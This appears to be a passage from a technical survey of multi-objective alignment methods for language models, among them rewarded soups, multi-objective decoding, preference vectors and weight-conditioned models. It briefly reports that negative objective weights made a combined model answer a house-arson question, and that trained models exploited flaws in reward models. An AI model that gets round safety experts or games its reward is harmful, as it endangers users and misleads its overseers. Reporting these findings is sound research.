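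Sometimes both readings matter. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) imagine an employer who assigns workers to tasks that expose them to toxic substances. Rotating the tasks can keep everyone's long-run average exposure low while giving someone a harmful dose in one day. They argue that such problems call for rules that apply to the day, the month and the long run together, and that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time.

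### What one point is worth

Suppose readability were scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The same answers would then score (0, 10) for B and (0.4, 4) for C. At equal weights, A would total 0.5 and B would total 5, because readability would count ten times as much as before. The patient would have to set w above about 0.91 to get the thorough answer.

A setting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales of the two scores. With these weights, a gain of one point of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 1.5 points of safety, since 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a gain of 10% of the helpfulness range offsets a loss of 15% of the safety range. If safety instead runs from 0 to 10 while helpfulness still runs from 0 to 1, the same gain offsets a loss of only 1.5% of the safety range.

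This is harder to see with scores learned from comparisons, because they have no natural range. Zhong and colleagues show that adding a constant to all of an objective's scores on a prompt does not change which model is best under a weighted sum. Multiplying the scores does affect the result, and under the Bradley–Terry model the gaps between scores are wider where raters choose more consistently. At equal weights, an objective on which raters agree strongly will therefore tend to outweigh one on which they are divided, even if it is less important.

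The common remedy is to rescale each score to run from 0 to 1:

r̃ᵢ = (rᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Wei and Niethammer find the minimum and maximum by training for each objective alone and recording the extremes, so the scaling depends on the scores those models reach. If safety scores can run from 0 to 10 but the trained models score only between 8 and 10, one point is a tenth of the possible range and half of the observed range. Scaling by the observed range instead of the possible range makes safety count five times as much at the same w.

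Another remedy replaces each score with its rank among a fixed set of answers. Ranks don't change when the scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order, and a single extreme score cannot distort them, but they discard the size of the gaps. If four answers have safety scores of 0.10, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the step from the dangerous answer at 0.10 to the safe one at 0.97 counts no more than the step from 0.97 to 0.98. Ranks also depend on which answers are in the set.

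Neither remedy determines how much moving from the lowest to the highest safety score is worth compared with the same move in helpfulness. A nonlinear change of scale can even change which outcomes a weighted sum can select. In the blood-test example, taking the square root of every score leaves A and B where they were but moves C to about (0.63, 0.63), where it wins at equal weights. Whether a weighted sum can select C therefore depends partly on the assumption that equal steps in a score are equally valuable, so that on a scale from 0 to 4, going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4.

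Even on fixed scales, equal steps in w need not produce equal changes in behaviour. If the reference model gives A and B half the time each and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives A 50% of the time at w = 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. Of the 11 settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight produce a model that gives one of the two answers at least 98% of the time. Wei and Niethammer warn that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar outcomes, and they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale instead. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the outcomes evenly along the front.

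### Measuring a whole front

To compare methods that offer many tradeoffs, researchers need to score a set of outcomes rather than a single one. The most common measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, they pick a reference point that is no better than any of the outcomes, draw a rectangle from it to each outcome and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, they measure a volume instead, and so on.

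In the blood-test example with (0, 0) as the reference point, A and B cover no area because each scores zero on one objective, so C's area of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is the whole hypervolume. With (−1, −1) as the reference point, A and B together cover 3, and C still adds 0.16, which is about 5% of the 3.16 total.

A distant reference point can hide large gaps in the set of outcomes found. In Shah and Jeewa's submarine game, the linear rule found only two of the ten Pareto-optimal routes but scored 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%. The route to the most valuable treasure accounts for about 770 of that score. Other measures can reveal the gaps, and the simplest is the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes found. Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring outcomes are. Inverted generational distance measures how far the true front lies from the outcomes found, but it requires knowing the true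 front, which is rarely possible for a language model.

Hypervolume also depends on the units of the scores. Zhong and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the parameters of separately trained models. When they trained with reinforcement learning and measured the outcomes with reward models, the hypervolumes were 915 and 517. When they trained the same starting model with direct preference optimization and measured how accurately it ranked pairs of answers, they were 0.322 and 0.319. Comparing hypervolumes across the two experiments therefore can't show which produced the better chatbot. A paper may instead report the area left uncovered between the reference point and the ideal point, which is 0.84 for A, B and C with (0, 0) as the reference. This measure is equally valid, but a lower value is better.

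Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which outcome. A model that gave readable answers to users who asked for thoroughness, and thorough answers to users who asked for readability, would score as well as one that gave both groups what they asked for. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an "ordering score", which checks whether raising the weight on an objective tends to raise that objective's score. In one of the paper's simulated city-planning tasks, the network with the largest hypervolume reached 14.2 million, against 3.6 million for a simpler network, but its ordering score was lower, at 0.67 against 0.86.

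## Combining models trained on separate rewards

A developer who wants to offer eleven tradeoffs between helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights in steps of 0.1, could train eleven models, each on a different weighted sum of the two rewards. The same steps give 66 settings for three objectives and 286 for four, so training a model for each soon becomes too expensive. Rewarded soups, a method Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one training run per objective, however many settings users can choose from.

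### One run per reward

The method has three steps:

1. Take a language model that already follows instructions and make one copy for each objective.
2. Train copy i with reinforcement learning on reward rᵢ alone, which gives parameters θᵢ.
3. When someone picks a tradeoff, average the parameters of the trained copies: θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Mθ_M.

The merging coefficients λᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. Each parameter is averaged separately. If a parameter is 0.20 in the helpfulness model and 0.30 in the harmlessness model, it becomes 0.23 with λ = (0.7, 0.3). The result, called a rewarded soup, is a single network the same size as each original model, so it takes no more compute to run. Making another soup with different coefficients requires no training.

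The coefficients λ set how much of each model goes into the soup, and they can differ from the objective weights w. Rame and colleagues either set λ equal to w or try several values of λ on sample prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted score. In their tests on image captions, both approaches came close to the best possible choice of λ. Personalized Soups, a method Jang and colleagues also published in 2023, merges models the same way and sets λ equal to w.

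### Why a shared start matters

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that works poorly, because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b behaves identically with a = 2, b = 3 and with a = −2, b = −3, but averaging the two settings gives a = b = 0, so the output is always zero. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in the attention layers of a language model in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Reversing the signs of two matrices in such a layer leaves their product, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged, but an equal average with the original layer cancels both matrices.

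Copies of one model that change only a little in training are much less likely to end up in such different places. Rame and colleagues state what they need from them as two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity:

r_k(Σλᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σλᵢr_k(θᵢ) for every objective k,

where r_k(θ) is the average score on objective k of the model with parameters θ. If the helpfulness model averages 0.8 on helpfulness and the harmlessness model averages 0.4, an equal soup of the two should average at least 0.6. By the second hypothesis, the soups cover the whole Pareto front. This is a stronger demand, since a soup could beat the straight line between its ingredients and still lose to a model trained directly on the weighted sum.

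Two approximations make the hypotheses plausible when the parameters stay close together. First, a network's output changes almost linearly with small changes to its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two networks has nearly the same effect as running both and averaging their outputs. Running both did somewhat better on image captions but took twice the computation. Second, a score usually curves downward around its maximum, so the score midway between two nearby points is at least the average of the scores at those points. Neither approximation helps with networks trained separately from scratch, and earlier researchers found that connectivity fails for such networks.

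### Tests on summaries

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, after tuning it to follow instructions. They trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the network. Two of the tasks were summarizing Reuters news articles and summarizing Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and another for factual accuracy.

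For comparison, the team trained a series of separate models on different weighted sums of the two rewards. The soups came close to matching them with only two training runs. The team measured the area left uncovered between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, the soups left 0.367 uncovered and the separate runs left 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

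The researchers also tested the soups on technical questions, film reviews and general assistance. The soups again scored above the straight line between the models they combined, and their front passed through the point reached by a model trained on the average of the two rewards. These tasks were easier because both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built.

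Doubling the training length did not break connectivity, but conflicting rewards caused problems. On image captions, soups matched separate runs for two measures of word overlap, with 0.140 uncovered in both cases. Soups did worse than separate runs when one of the rewards was METEOR, a measure that also credits synonyms, because training on it lowered the other scores. Adding a reward that conflicted with image quality also worsened an image generator's results. Rame and colleagues expect poor results from fully opposed rewards, since training on them moves the parameters further apart. They acknowledge that no full theory guarantees connectivity, and that their argument for reaching the best model covers only users whose preferences fit a weighted sum.

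### When the best model is not a soup

Part of the difficulty is visible in a simple case that they solve exactly. Suppose each score falls with the squared distance from its best model, at a rate kᵢ:

rᵢ(θ) = rᵢ(θᵢ) − kᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

The best model for the weighted sum is then a soup with λᵢ proportional to wᵢkᵢ. If the second score falls four times as fast as the first, a user who wants equal objective weights should get 20% of the first model and 80% of the second, not the 50/50 mix that setting λ equal to w would give.

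Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which no soup is right. Their imaginary network has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). The table compares four ways of serving a user who weights the two rewards equally.

| Model | Parameters | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted score |
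|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal soup | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best possible soup | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Merged backbones | (2, −0.58) | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.60 |

The cause is unequal curvature. The two rewards are equally sensitive to x, so the best compromise on x is halfway between 1 and 3. But r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, so the best compromise on y is four fifths of the way from 1 to −1. A soup applies one λ to every parameter, so it cannot move halfway on x and four fifths of the way on y.

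Rame and colleagues bound the loss in such cases. Suppose each model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. At equal objective weights, the best soup scores 0.75. If the two curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 for any parameter, no model can score above 0.78, so the soup is nearly optimal. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92.

Xie and colleagues' Bone Soups fixes the problem in this example by training two "backbone" models on mixtures of the rewards, 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂, rather than on r₁ and r₂ separately. The backbones' optima are (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45), and their average is almost exactly the true optimum. Averaging introduces less error because every parameter in each backbone is already a compromise between the two rewards.

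In general, each backbone gives a share b to its main reward and divides the rest equally among the others. To serve a user, the method finds the λ for which the backbones' mixtures add up to the user's w. With two objectives,

λ₁ = (w₁ + b − 1)/(2b − 1).

With b = 0.7, a user who sets w₁ to 0.7 gets the first backbone unchanged, since it was trained for exactly that tradeoff. At w₁ = 0.8 the coefficients are 1.25 and −0.25, so the method moves past the first backbone, away from the second. Values of b near 0.5 would make the two backbones almost identical, and b = 1 would give rewarded soups. The researchers try b = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the normal training time and continue with the best.

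In the sequel *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the repair helps when each reward has the same curvature in every direction but the two rewards' curvatures differ. In that case, with b = 0.7, Bone Soups scores higher than a rewarded soup that uses λ = w for every w₁ between about 0.12 and 0.88. But under the same curvature assumptions, a rewarded soup with λᵢ proportional to wᵢkᵢ would reach the optimum exactly, so the two-parameter example is a better argument for new ingredients than the theorem.

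The sequel also reports a practical advantage of training on a mixture of rewards. Models trained on a single reward drifted from their starting point faster, sometimes to the point of collapse. In a question-answering task, a model trained on a mixture that favoured factual accuracy was more accurate than one trained on accuracy alone, presumably because the other rewards corrected some of the accuracy reward's errors.

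On real models, the gains varied. With Llama-2 7B, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. For two measures of summary quality, Bone Soups had 1.12 and rewarded soups 0.61. On question answering with the smaller T5-large, Bone Soups led on all three pairs of objectives, and its largest lead was 0.35 to 0.28. Some of the difference could come from an extra step that moves the merged parameters 10% to 50% further from the starting model. Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4, not people, to judge the answers.

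### Mixing probabilities instead of parameters

Shi and colleagues avoid merging altogether. Their method, multi-objective decoding, keeps the separately trained models, or experts, and combines their predictions as they write. It rests on the exact solution of the training problem with a drift penalty. If expert i is optimal for reward rᵢ, then

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β).

The derivation takes three steps:

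1. Dividing by the reference model gives exp(rᵢ/β) ∝ πᵢ/π_ref, so an expert's probabilities reveal its reward up to a constant for each prompt.
2. Raising each ratio to the power wᵢ and multiplying gives exp(Σwᵢrᵢ/β) ∝ Π(πᵢ/π_ref)^wᵢ. Because the objective weights sum to one, the right-hand side equals Ππᵢ^wᵢ/π_ref.
3. The optimum for the weighted sum is π_ref · exp(Σwᵢrᵢ/β), rescaled. Substituting the second step cancels π_ref and leaves

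π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_M(y|x)^w_M.

The formula works without further training or access to the reward models, provided that all experts were trained with the same reference model and β. Suppose two experts assign two possible answers probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). With equal objective weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same probabilities that training on the average of the two rewards would have produced.

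Multiplying the experts' probabilities favours answers that both are fairly likely to give. If a helpfulness expert gives a dangerous answer 90% of the time and a safety expert gives it 0.1% of the time, averaging their probabilities would produce it 45% of the time, compared with about 9% under the product rule.

The rule can also produce compromise answers that both experts rarely give. In the earlier blood-test example, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, an expert in thoroughness and an expert in readability would each give the balanced answer C only 0.25% of the time. Their product gives it 16% of the time, matching the exact solution for equal weights.

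Another example from Shi and colleagues shows why those small probabilities matter. On two rewards, answer 1 scores (1, −1) and answer 2 scores (−1, 1). Of the two remaining answers, one scores (0, 0) and the other (0.5, 0.5). Without a drift penalty, the first expert would always give answer 1 and the second would always give answer 2. Both would give the other two answers zero probability, so no method that relies only on the experts could tell which of them is the better compromise. A suitable drift penalty keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give, and the differences between these probabilities provide the missing information.

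### From whole answers to single tokens

The derivation concerns the probabilities of complete answers. There are far too many possible answers to compare, so multi-objective decoding builds the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it raises each expert's probability for a token to the weight of that expert's objective, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product.

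This is only an approximation, because a token that scores well at one step can lead to continuations on which the experts disagree. Suppose both experts begin with "Yes" or "No" equally often and agree completely on what follows "No". After "Yes", there are two possible continuations. One expert gives the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and the other expert does the reverse. The product rule gives "Yes" a probability of only 17% when applied to complete answers, but 50% when applied to the first token alone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may lower quality.

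Imperfect experts add another error. If each expert's log-probability for any answer is within L of its optimal value, and the experts and their optimal versions are all within C of the reference model, the loss in penalized reward is at most 2e^C · L. This guarantees a small loss when L and C are both small, but L can grow with answer length because log-probabilities add up over tokens. A consistent error of 0.01 per token makes L equal to 3 for a 300-token answer.

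The main drawback is that every expert has to run for every token. Developers can reduce the memory needed by storing the experts as low-rank adapters on one shared network, or spread them over several machines. The benefit is that the experts can differ in size and architecture as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined two models with 13 billion parameters and a programming model with 7 billion. One setting with unequal objective weights improved on the programming model by 8% in code and 33% in mathematics. With equal weights, the combination scored 22.0 in programming, below the 26.2 that the weakest of the three models scored alone.

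They also prove that parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee. With the usual drift penalty, no λ gives the best model for some combinations of networks, rewards and objective weights. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases arise. The two methods coincide in the special case where training changes only a final linear layer. Averaging the parameters then averages the raw scores from which the network computes its token probabilities, which is equivalent to applying the product rule to each token.

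In tests with Llama-2 7B, multi-objective decoding generally produced better fronts than rewarded soups. Its overall reward was 12.8% higher when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. Separate training runs did better at balancing harmlessness with humour. But when Xie and colleagues compared decoding with soups using their own experts, the hypervolumes were almost the same. Decoding scored 1.08 and soups 1.06 on helpfulness against harmlessness, while decoding scored 1.09 and soups 1.12 on helpfulness against humour. The advantage of decoding seems to depend on the experts as much as on the method.

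The formula also works with negative objective weights, which creates a risk. With all the weight on helpfulness, the harmlessness score was −8.26. It fell to −11.96 with a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. At 5 and −4, the combined model enthusiastically answered a question about setting fire to a house, while a rewarded soup with the same coefficients repeated a single word. A safety expert therefore contains enough information to make a model less safe, so a provider that offers this kind of control has to restrict the weights users can choose.

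### Subtracting an opposite model

Preference vectors return to parameters and use subtraction deliberately. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each objective with direct preference optimization. One learns from the raters' choices and the other from the same choices with the labels swapped, so it learns to be unhelpful or harmful. The difference between their parameters is the preference vector, φ = θ₊ − θ₋. To set a tradeoff, the researchers add scaled vectors to the starting model:

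θ = θ_base + η_helpful · φ_helpful + η_harmless · φ_harmless.

The scaling factors η need not sum to one, so a user can strengthen both qualities at once. Varying them between −1 and 1 shifted both scores smoothly. A developer can also add an objective later without retraining the others. When the team added vectors for emotional support and honesty to Llama 3.2 3B, all four scores were above the starting model's, though the additions lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

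Subtracting the opposite model improved both scores compared with using the positive models alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness rose from 1.27 to 3.25. Some of the improvement could come from a larger step, since the researchers used the same η for both versions. The changes from the two opposite trainings had a cosine similarity of about −0.7, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If the two changes were equally large, their difference would be about 1.8 times as long as either one.

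On the same 8B model, preference vectors scored higher than rewarded soups for helpfulness (2.00 against 1.81) but lower for harmlessness (3.25 against 5.57). The model using preference vectors refused 10% of benign factual questions, compared with 19% for the soup. Its training took 4 hours on eight processors, compared with 31 hours for the soup. Human judges preferred its answers for helpfulness by a wide margin, but narrowly preferred the soup's answers for harmlessness.

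The lower refusal rate and training time probably come more from direct preference optimization than from the vectors, since the soups used reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from models trained with reinforcement learning, harmlessness rose to 5.93, but the combined model refused 70% of the benign questions. The direction of these vectors also varied between training runs. Helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.999 for the original vectors. Choosing η still takes trial and error, and an η of 1 for both qualities does not correspond to any particular exchange rate between them.

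### Guidance while writing

*Merge and Guide* combines both approaches. The first stage uses Bone Soups to build a model for the user's objective weights. The second adds a value model, a network that estimates for each possible next token what score the finished answer will receive. At every step, the method picks the token that maximizes

π_merged(token) · exp(γ · V(token)),

where V is the estimate and γ sets the strength of the guidance. There is one value model per objective, but the method merges their parameters too, so only two networks have to run, however many objectives there are.

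Xie and colleagues argue that guidance needs a suitable starting model because it can only select from that model's candidate tokens. In a summarization test, the results of guiding a fixed model stayed in a narrow cluster at every guidance strength they tried. Building a new base model for each tradeoff gave a much wider and better front. They also found that linear mode connectivity holds for value models in two of three pairs of objectives. In the third, a few merged models fell slightly below the straight line.

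MATO (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. Its experts are copies of one language model with different instructions, such as "use concise language". MATO estimates how well an answer fits an instruction by comparing the probability of the answer's tokens with and without that instruction. It then combines the copies using the same product rule as multi-objective decoding, and adds a copy that has all the instructions at once. To strengthen the combined effect, it makes 80 small updates to the probabilities of each token.

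Unlike the other methods, MATO changes the objective weights as it writes. If R̂_k is the estimated reward for instruction k so far, the new weight is proportional to

w_k · exp(−R̂_k/τ),

so instructions that have received too little attention gain influence. The constant τ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the method reacts. Suppose a user chooses 0.9 for expertise and 0.1 for accessibility. Once the estimate for expertise is about 2.2 points ahead, the two weights are equal, because e^2.2 ≈ 9. The user's setting is therefore a starting point that the method can override to protect the neglected objective. This is closer in spirit to the Chebyshev rule than to a fixed weighted sum.

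Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four instructions drawn from a list of 107 preferences. On Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o gave it an average score of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for putting all the instructions into one prompt. The lowest of the four scores rose from 3.23 to 3.42 on average. These gains are modest given that MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for multi-objective decoding, but multi-objective decoding first needed 131 hours of training.

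### Costs, guarantees and fronts

The table compares the methods for M objectives. "Exact" means that the method provably gives the best model for the weighted sum.

| Method | Full training runs | Running cost per token | When exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One per setting | One network | If training finds the optimum |
| Rewarded soups | M | One network | Quadratic rewards with matching curvature |
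| Bone Soups | M, plus short trials | One network | At the backbones' own settings, if training finds the optimum |
| Multi-objective decoding | M | M networks | Optimal experts and whole-answer probabilities |
| Preference vectors | 2M | One network | No guarantee |
| Merge and Guide | M models and M value models | Two networks | No guarantee for the combined method |
| MATO | None | One network with M + 2 prompts | No guarantee |

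Merging is more efficient to run when many users share a few settings, because a provider can build each soup once and reuse it. If every user has a different setting, the provider has to store or rebuild a full set of parameters for each one. Multi-objective decoding can serve all these users with the same experts by changing only the exponents.

The published fronts do not show which method is best because they depend on different reward models and starting models. In a more recent comparison, Luo and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Separate training runs and multi-objective decoding produced smooth, evenly spread fronts but generally scored lower than methods that only prompted the model. The researchers suspect that the training data matched the test prompts poorly, and they found that trained models sometimes exploited flaws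 in the reward models. Prompting alone gave high scores but poor control over the balance. MATO had the best front of the training-free methods. A model that already follows instructions well may therefore gain little quality from separate experts, though they still make the tradeoff easier to adjust.

All of these methods assume that someone can supply the weights. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that users seldom express their wishes as explicit weights. Their method maximizes one primary objective and requires each of the others to stay above a minimum, such as a set rate at which raters prefer the model's answers on safety. In a small artificial problem with a known Pareto front, this method came close to the front, while models trained on single rewards or weighted combinations missed large parts of it. A minimum is easier to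 interpret than a weight of 0.4, but the developer has to set it before training, and users cannot change it afterwards.

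## Telling one model which tradeoff to make

A weight-conditioned model takes the tradeoff as part of its input. The provider trains and stores one network, and users who want different tradeoffs can share it without merging parameters. The model therefore has to learn to answer the same prompt differently for different tradeoffs. Researchers have tried three kinds of input: scores that the answer should reach, a direction in which the scores should rise, and the weights on the objectives.

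### Requesting scores

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes target scores. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who built the HelpSteer dataset for it, describe these steps:

1. Train a network on human ratings to predict an answer's attribute scores.
2. Use this network to label a collection of existing conversations.
3. Train the language model to imitate each answer, given the prompt and the answer's scores.

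In an optional last step, the model trains on answers it has written itself. Bad answers are useful examples too, because they are labeled with their low scores. After training, users put the scores they want in the prompt, such as 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity.

Nothing in step 3 checks whether a new answer earns the requested scores. For SteerLM 2.0, Wang and colleagues added a check based on Bayes' rule:

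P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where a is the list of requested scores. The first factor on the right comes from a reward model. The team sampled several answers from the original SteerLM model and trained the new model to bring its probabilities closer to this formula, which favours answers likely to have the requested scores. Drift can also be a problem. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a reimplementation of SteerLM strayed far from its starting model and had a very high perplexity, a sign of improbable text.

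Users can also request combinations of scores that no answer can have. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Nobody can summarize the play usefully in a few words, so no training example resembles the request, and the result is unpredictable.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) use scores from reward models in place of ratings. They rescale each objective to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, write the scores into the prompts, and train the model to imitate the answers. Few existing answers score well on several objectives at once, so they then have the model write new ones, requesting the maximum score on every objective but one and a random score on the remaining one. They discard new answers that fall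 below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective, and train the model on the rest along with the best of the original data.

Users of this method give each objective a weight, and a fixed rule converts the weights into target scores. The table shows three possible rules for two objectives, with each target expressed as a fraction of that score's range.

| Objective weights | Proportional rule | Rule with p = 2 | Rule used in most tests |
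|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.97, 0.24) | (1.00, 0.40) |
| (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |

At equal weights, the proportional rule sets a middling target for both objectives, even if a better answer exists. The other rules come from choosing targets z₁ and z₂ that maximize w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ under an assumed limit on what is attainable, (z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1. With p = 2, the attainable targets fill a quarter circle. As p grows, the region approaches a square, where both maxima are attainable together. Yang and colleagues adapted the last rule from this extreme case, so at equal weights it sets both targets to the top score, which no answer can reach if the objectives conflict. They found that the choice of p made little difference, which suggests that the targets steer the model in a general direction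 more than they specify exact scores.

Their method produced better fronts than rewarded soups or separate training runs, and took about 10% of the separate runs' computing time. In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) also state a desired score for each objective in the prompt.

### Choosing a direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues avoid impossible requests with a method called Directional Preference Alignment. The input is a list of numbers v whose squares sum to one, and the reward is v₁r₁ + … + v_M r_M. Unlike objective weights, these numbers can be negative. Suppose a long answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 9 for verbosity, while a short one scores 7 and 4. The short answer gets the higher reward when v = (0.8, −0.6), by 3.2 to 1.0, and the long answer does when v = (0.8, 0.6), by 11.8 to 8.0.

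For each training prompt, the researchers pick a random direction, have the model write several answers, and keep the one with the highest reward in that direction. They train the model to imitate the selected answers, then repeat the process. Every direction has a highest-scoring answer, so every request is feasible, but a user can no longer ask for a particular score. On Mistral 7B, the method gave control over helpfulness and verbosity and was competitive with direct preference optimization.

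If no component of v is negative, dividing v by the sum of its components gives objective weights, so (0.8, 0.6) is equivalent to about (0.57, 0.43). Like any weighted sum, the method therefore cannot select compromises that lie in a dent in the front. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues add that a weighted sum is ambiguous when used to choose training examples. At equal weights, answers scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) tie, so either could be chosen as the training example for that setting.

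### Objective weights as input

MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, puts the objective weights in the prompt. As Lee and colleagues describe the training, the model writes two answers under randomly chosen weights, and direct preference optimization trains it to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum. The method uses only the order of the two answers, so if one is better on every objective, it is preferred under all weights and the pair provides no information about the tradeoff. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method on LLaMA-2-7B, the model's answers barely changed with the weights, even after extra training. Gupta and colleagues did get a range of tradeoffs when they trained a larger model, PaLM 2, for longer.

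He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt, but their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), uses them as target scores as well. It trains the model with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum and subtracts a penalty,

max(0, MSE(average scores, w) − φ),

where MSE is the mean squared difference and φ is the deviation allowed without penalty. At each step, the algorithm balances the two terms by looking for a change that improves both. In a small game about a fisherman who can fish or gather wood, training on the weighted sum alone usually let one activity dominate. MOC kept the two close to the requested proportions.

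He and colleagues normalize each score to a running average of 1, and no objective weight exceeds 1. The penalty alone would therefore have the odd side effect of holding every score at or below its average. Only the weighted sum pushes scores higher.

MOC nevertheless had the largest hypervolumes in their tests. For humour and helpfulness it reached 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context and 6.1 for rewarded soups. The scores for harmlessness and helpfulness were closer, at 10.2 for MOC, 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 8.9 for rewarded soups. MOC's outputs followed the order of the weights perfectly. So did the outputs of separately trained models, but there were only five of these models. MOC also handled weights it hadn't been trained on, though this was a mild test because training had covered the whole range in steps of 0.1.

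Two other methods build the weights into the network. Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, gives each layer an adapter of the form

U · diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, s·w₁, …, s·w_M) · Vᵀ.

Training sets the matrices U and V, the shared values σ and the scale s. The provider inserts the user's weights when the model runs, so doubling w₁ doubles the first objective's contribution to every adapter. Conditional Language Policy, from 2024, keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them in proportions that depend on w. This resembles a rewarded soup, except that training optimizes the mixtures themselves.

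| Method | Input | Training signal | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Target attribute scores | Imitation of labelled answers | Requests that no answer can satisfy |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target reward-model scores | Imitation of scored answers, old and new | Impossible targets, reliance on particular reward models |
| Directional Preference Alignment | A direction | Imitation of the best of several answers | No selection of compromises in a dent |
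| MO-ODPO | Objective weights in the prompt | Order of two answers by weighted sum | No spread if the same answer always wins |
| MOC | Objective weights in the prompt | Weighted sum and distance from w | Penalty that can hold scores down |
| Panacea | Objective weights in the adapters | Weighted sum, averaged over sampled weights | Neglect of rare or difficult weights |
| Conditional Language Policy | Objective weights that mix parameters | Weighted sum, averaged over sampled weights | The same neglect, plus storage for the copies |

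### Which weights to train on

The neglect in the last two rows comes from maximizing an average. Suppose 90% of the weights sampled in training are easy to serve and 10% are hard. One model has a weighted score of 2.0 on the easy weights and 1.0 on the hard ones, for an average of 1.9. Another scores 2.5 and 0.5, for an average of 2.3. Training on the average favours the second model, although it scores half as high for users with hard weights.

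Developers usually draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two objectives and equal parameters (α, α), α alone controls the distribution's shape. At α = 1, all weights are equally likely, and 60% of draws give each objective a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. This share rises to 96% at α = 5, which favours even tradeoffs, and falls to 41% at α = 0.5, which favours the extremes.

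Lee and colleagues compared these three distributions on prompts from Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset. Setting α = 5 gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where its results were bunched together. For that second pair, α = 0.5 recovered much of the missing range. A developer who used one distribution for both pairs would have got poor results on one of them, and could not have known which one before training.

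### MAESTRO

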